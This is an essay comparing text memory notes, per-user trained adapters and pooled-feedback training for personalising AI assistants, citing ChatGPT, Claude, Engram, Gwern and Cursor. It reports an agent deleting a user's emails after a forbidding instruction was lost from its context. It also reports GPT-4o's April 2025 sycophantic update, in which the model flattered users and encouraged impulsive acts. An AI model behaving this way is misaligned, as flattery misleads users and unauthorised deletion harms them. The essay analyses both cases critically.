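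The Celsius request suits a saved memory because it includes the words "from now on". OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, and notes that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats.

Claude similarly combines a search of earlier conversations with a memory that carries over into new ones, as Anthropic describes in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The memory is on by default for individual plans, but Claude does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status in it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

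Both companies also let users keep a project's notes separate from the rest. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that each Claude project has its own memory, so that irrelevant information doesn't crowd the prompt. ChatGPT offers a project-only memory setting. This keeps a preference from affecting unrelated chats, but a user who asks for Celsius in a chemistry project may have to ask again elsewhere.

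A text note is the easiest of the three to inspect and correct. ChatGPT can show which memories, chats or files contributed to an answer, though OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. Deleting information takes more work, because it can be stored in several places. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and the "Don't mention this again" option leaves the original source in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

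### How well notes work

In June 2026, OpenAI described three tests of ChatGPT's memory: whether it carries useful context into new chats, whether it follows preferences, and whether it keeps its information current. For example, a note that the user is planning a party for next Saturday is out of date by Sunday. The company compared its memory systems from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The later two use "dreaming", a background process that picks out useful information from a user's chats. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's results for those two:

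| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

This is a large improvement in a year, but by OpenAI's own measure ChatGPT still failed to follow preferences more than a quarter of the time. The scores don't show whether the system never saved the preference, failed to find it, or gave it to a model that didn't follow it.

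A model can also apply stored notes where the user doesn't want them. Jessy Lin of Engram told Sequoia Capital that she didn't want ChatGPT's memory to mix her personal and work lives, and joked about an assistant that recommends bed sheets because she trained a model on a GPU the week before. Measurements by Stephan and colleagues suggest that instructions in prompts do have this weakness, at least in the 2023 model they tested.

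A long history may also have to be shortened when the system runs out of room, and instructions can be lost. The independent writer Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, points to an AI agent that deleted a user's emails after the instruction not to do so had dropped out of its shortened context. Repeatedly rewriting a summary can also change what a note means. "Wants temperatures in Celsius" could become "prefers metric units" after a few rounds, which is the same unwarranted inference that a model can add when it generates training examples. The user can still read the summary and correct it.

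### Comparing the prompt with the weights

Two experiments that compared a prompt with a weight update point in different directions.

O'Neill and colleagues found that the original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the relevant invented fact was in its prompt. After twenty updates to its weights, it correctly answered only 46% of questions about earlier facts, even with varied training examples. The first figure comes from lenient grading and the second from strict grading, but grading alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Text also has a structural advantage, because adding a twentieth note doesn't change the first.

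However, the researchers got the 91% by putting the right fact in the prompt every time. A memory system has a harder task because it must first find that fact among everything the user has said. If the system finds the right fact 80% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 91% of the time, the overall rate is about 73%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that updating the weights matched or beat a full written profile of the user's preferences. They suggest that interactions carry information that is hard to put into a prompt, which is plausible because a profile containing the word "concise" doesn't specify how short a summary should be, and each reply from the simulated user narrowed that down. But the same model was both the user and the judge, so the updated model also had many chances to learn what that judge counted as "casual". A profile with a few approved summaries attached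 would have been a stronger baseline.

The results are compatible if text works best for information that a user can state exactly, and training works best for habits that are easier to show than to describe. If so, the Celsius request should be stored as text, while a novelist's taste in sentences might be worth training into an adapter, given enough examples.

Storing a single short preference as a text note would also take less computation than training on it, even over years of ordinary use. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so one step on 64 sentences of 14 tokens takes about as much as reading a ten-token note 270 times. Measuring perplexity on 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens after the update is equivalent to another 2,500 readings. The system also has to generate the 64 sentences, and it may need many training steps.

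Training can be easier to justify when the alternative is rereading a company's files. Engram's Dan Biderman told Sequoia Capital that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens when the best frontier models would need 100,000. He was describing knowledge of people, teams and priorities that no single document contains. If the answers are as good, savings of that size could quickly cover the cost of training.

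### One adapter per user

A personal adapter is a small set of trained values for one user. All users share one copy of the original weights, which takes far less storage than giving each user a full copy of the model. The rank-16 adapters in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment have about 33 million values, or 66 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take up about 66 terabytes, compared with about 8,000 terabytes for a million copies of the 4-billion-parameter model.

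Lack of data is a bigger obstacle than storage. Only about 3% of WildChat conversations showed enough signs of feedback to be included in WildFeedback, the subset that Kleine Buening and colleagues used. At that rate, a person who has 200 conversations a year would supply about six useful ones, possibly on six different subjects. A system can partly compensate by learning from other people first, as Augenstein and colleagues' hypernetwork does, but this helps unusual users least.

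There is little evidence on side effects, because neither Augenstein and colleagues nor Kleine Buening and colleagues showed whether a personalized model still reasoned as well or got its facts right. The closest measurement comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who found that general ability fell after twenty updates. Those updates taught invented facts, so a series of style preferences might do less damage, or a different kind.

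A bad personal adapter harms only its owner, which makes the harm easier to miss. If one nightly update in a thousand went wrong, a service with a million users would produce a thousand damaged adapters every night. Automatic checks could catch the ones that collapse, but they might miss an adapter that had become slightly worse at French, and its owner might assume the assistant had always been mediocre at it.

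An adapter is also tied to the weights it was trained with, whereas text notes carry over to a new model unchanged. When the developer releases a new model, it has to retrain every adapter, so it must keep the users' messages or something derived from them. Keeping the messages also lets the developer remove one preference properly, by retraining the adapter without it. Training on the opposite preference is quicker but may only hide the earlier one.

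### Companies that sell trained memory

Engram is the best-documented company in this area, and it has started with teams instead of individuals. Biderman told Sequoia Capital that either would work, but that teams collect more context over the years and are more disciplined about collecting it. Starting with teams in effect avoids the problem of sparse personal histories. Lin said that the company trains several kinds of adapter, using supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Engram needs access to the weights, so open models are the easiest to work with.

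Lin argues for separate models on the grounds that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what others want. A single model can't learn two firms' incompatible ways of doing the same task unless its input also identifies the firm.

Engram launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million in funding. As of August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, it was developing agents for large workspaces in Notion and models for law firms with Harvey, and its work with Microsoft 365 was a pilot. Although the company was founded on training, the Harvey research keeps a good deal outside the weights, combining the knowledge in them with structured notes and document search.

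The company's public claims go well beyond its public evidence. A company description on the job board of the investor General Catalyst states that each model spends "the equivalent of hundreds of years studying your context", but this doesn't show what the model learns in that time. The strongest figures come from Cartridges, academic research that preceded the company. According to Amplify Partners, another investment firm, the main result was that Cartridges matched the performance of a model with the text in its prompt on difficult tests with long documents, while using 38.6 times less memory.

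A Cartridge is a compact, trained substitute for the internal record that a model builds as it reads a text. The model's own weights can stay frozen. Cartridges are good evidence that training can compress a large set of documents, but they don't show that a model's weights can be updated repeatedly from feedback without damage.

In a talk published as AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026), Engram co-founder Jack Morris gave an illustration, rather than a reported experiment, of a model trained on financial reports until its loss was about 0.0001, while the text it generated collapsed. He also said that further training can overwrite earlier learning, and that in Engram's early experiments more data and longer training eventually stopped helping. His graph of depth rising steadily with computation showed the company's goal rather than a measured result.

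Other companies are aiming at individuals. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports on First Person Labs, whose premise is that models can become more personal than ChatGPT's memory or Claude Code's notes on users' preferences make them.

### Gwern's case for constant updates

Gwern, who argues for personal weights, wants a model that imitates one person's values and preferences and trains on new material as it arrives. He argues that an hour spent correcting a frozen model is wasted because the corrections don't change the weights. Storing them as instructions fills up the context, and each new instruction may backfire. If a correction instead removed an error permanently, the remaining errors would become rarer and teaching the model would be worth the effort.

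Gwern also proposes to address the shortage of data by having the model ask its user well-chosen questions instead of waiting for feedback, and by training it on the user's archives and on synthetic text generated from them. He expects this to produce billions of tokens per person. Much of the evidence about narrow batches would therefore not apply to his proposal, which uses far more data than taking gradient steps on one message about temperatures.

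His weakest claim is that forgetting is "largely solved by a small amount of replay and overparameterized models". He adds that public web text can substitute for the original training data. Bethune and colleagues' results on replay and model size support part of this, but web text does not include the data from the later stages of an assistant's training, which a personal model also needs.

The best reason to still take the claim seriously is that most of the experiments that found severe forgetting used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and frontier models may have much more room for new material. Nobody has published a test of daily personal updates on a frontier model. Gwern concedes that finetuning on information works less well than putting the same information in the prompt, and proposes narrowing the gap with paraphrases, self-generated questions and more analysis during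 training.

### Pooling feedback from many users

Firms that train shared weights normally collect feedback from many people first, which gives the training data the variety that one message lacks. A single release is also much easier to test than a million adapters. Kleine Buening and colleagues got about 50,000 training items from their 14,000 conversations. Training on these items slightly improved two Olmo models with 7 billion parameters, by 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, with no losses on the other tests.

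A user's note can end up in such a pool. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts. Deleting the note would not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of the startup Trajectory discusses how companies can learn from interactions without training on customer data.

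Pooling also causes errors, the simplest of which is favoring the majority. Suppose 60% of users want Fahrenheit and 40% want Celsius, and the model can't tell them apart. Always answering in Fahrenheit satisfies 60% of them. Answering in each unit as often as users want it satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), so training for approval pushes the model to ignore the minority completely. More pooled data doesn't fix this, because the model still can't tell which users want Celsius, but a note recording who they are does.

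Pooling votes reduces random noise but leaves any bias that users share. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 52% of the time. With ten votes from one user, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the two-point bias is undetectable. With 100,000 pooled votes, the standard error is 0.16 points, so the bias is clear and a model trained on those votes can learn it.

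OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

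OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

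The update went out on April 25, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. Restoring the earlier model took about a day. A shared update can therefore be quick to undo, partly because many people notice the fault at once, but this one reached a very large number of users in those few days. OpenAI also found that the memory feature sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

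The coding tool Cursor retrained on pooled feedback far more often, and with a narrower signal. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) reports that the feature handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data from it took one and a half to two hours. Frequent releases kept the training data on-policy, meaning that the feedback was always on the current model's suggestions.

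Cursor illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A reward based on the acceptance rate alone would have taught it to withhold suggestions unless acceptance was almost certain.

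The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with a fifth fewer interruptions. This is a real improvement, and the signal used to achieve it needs little interpretation. But accepting a suggestion shows only that the code looked right when it appeared, and the programmer may not find a bug in it until days later.
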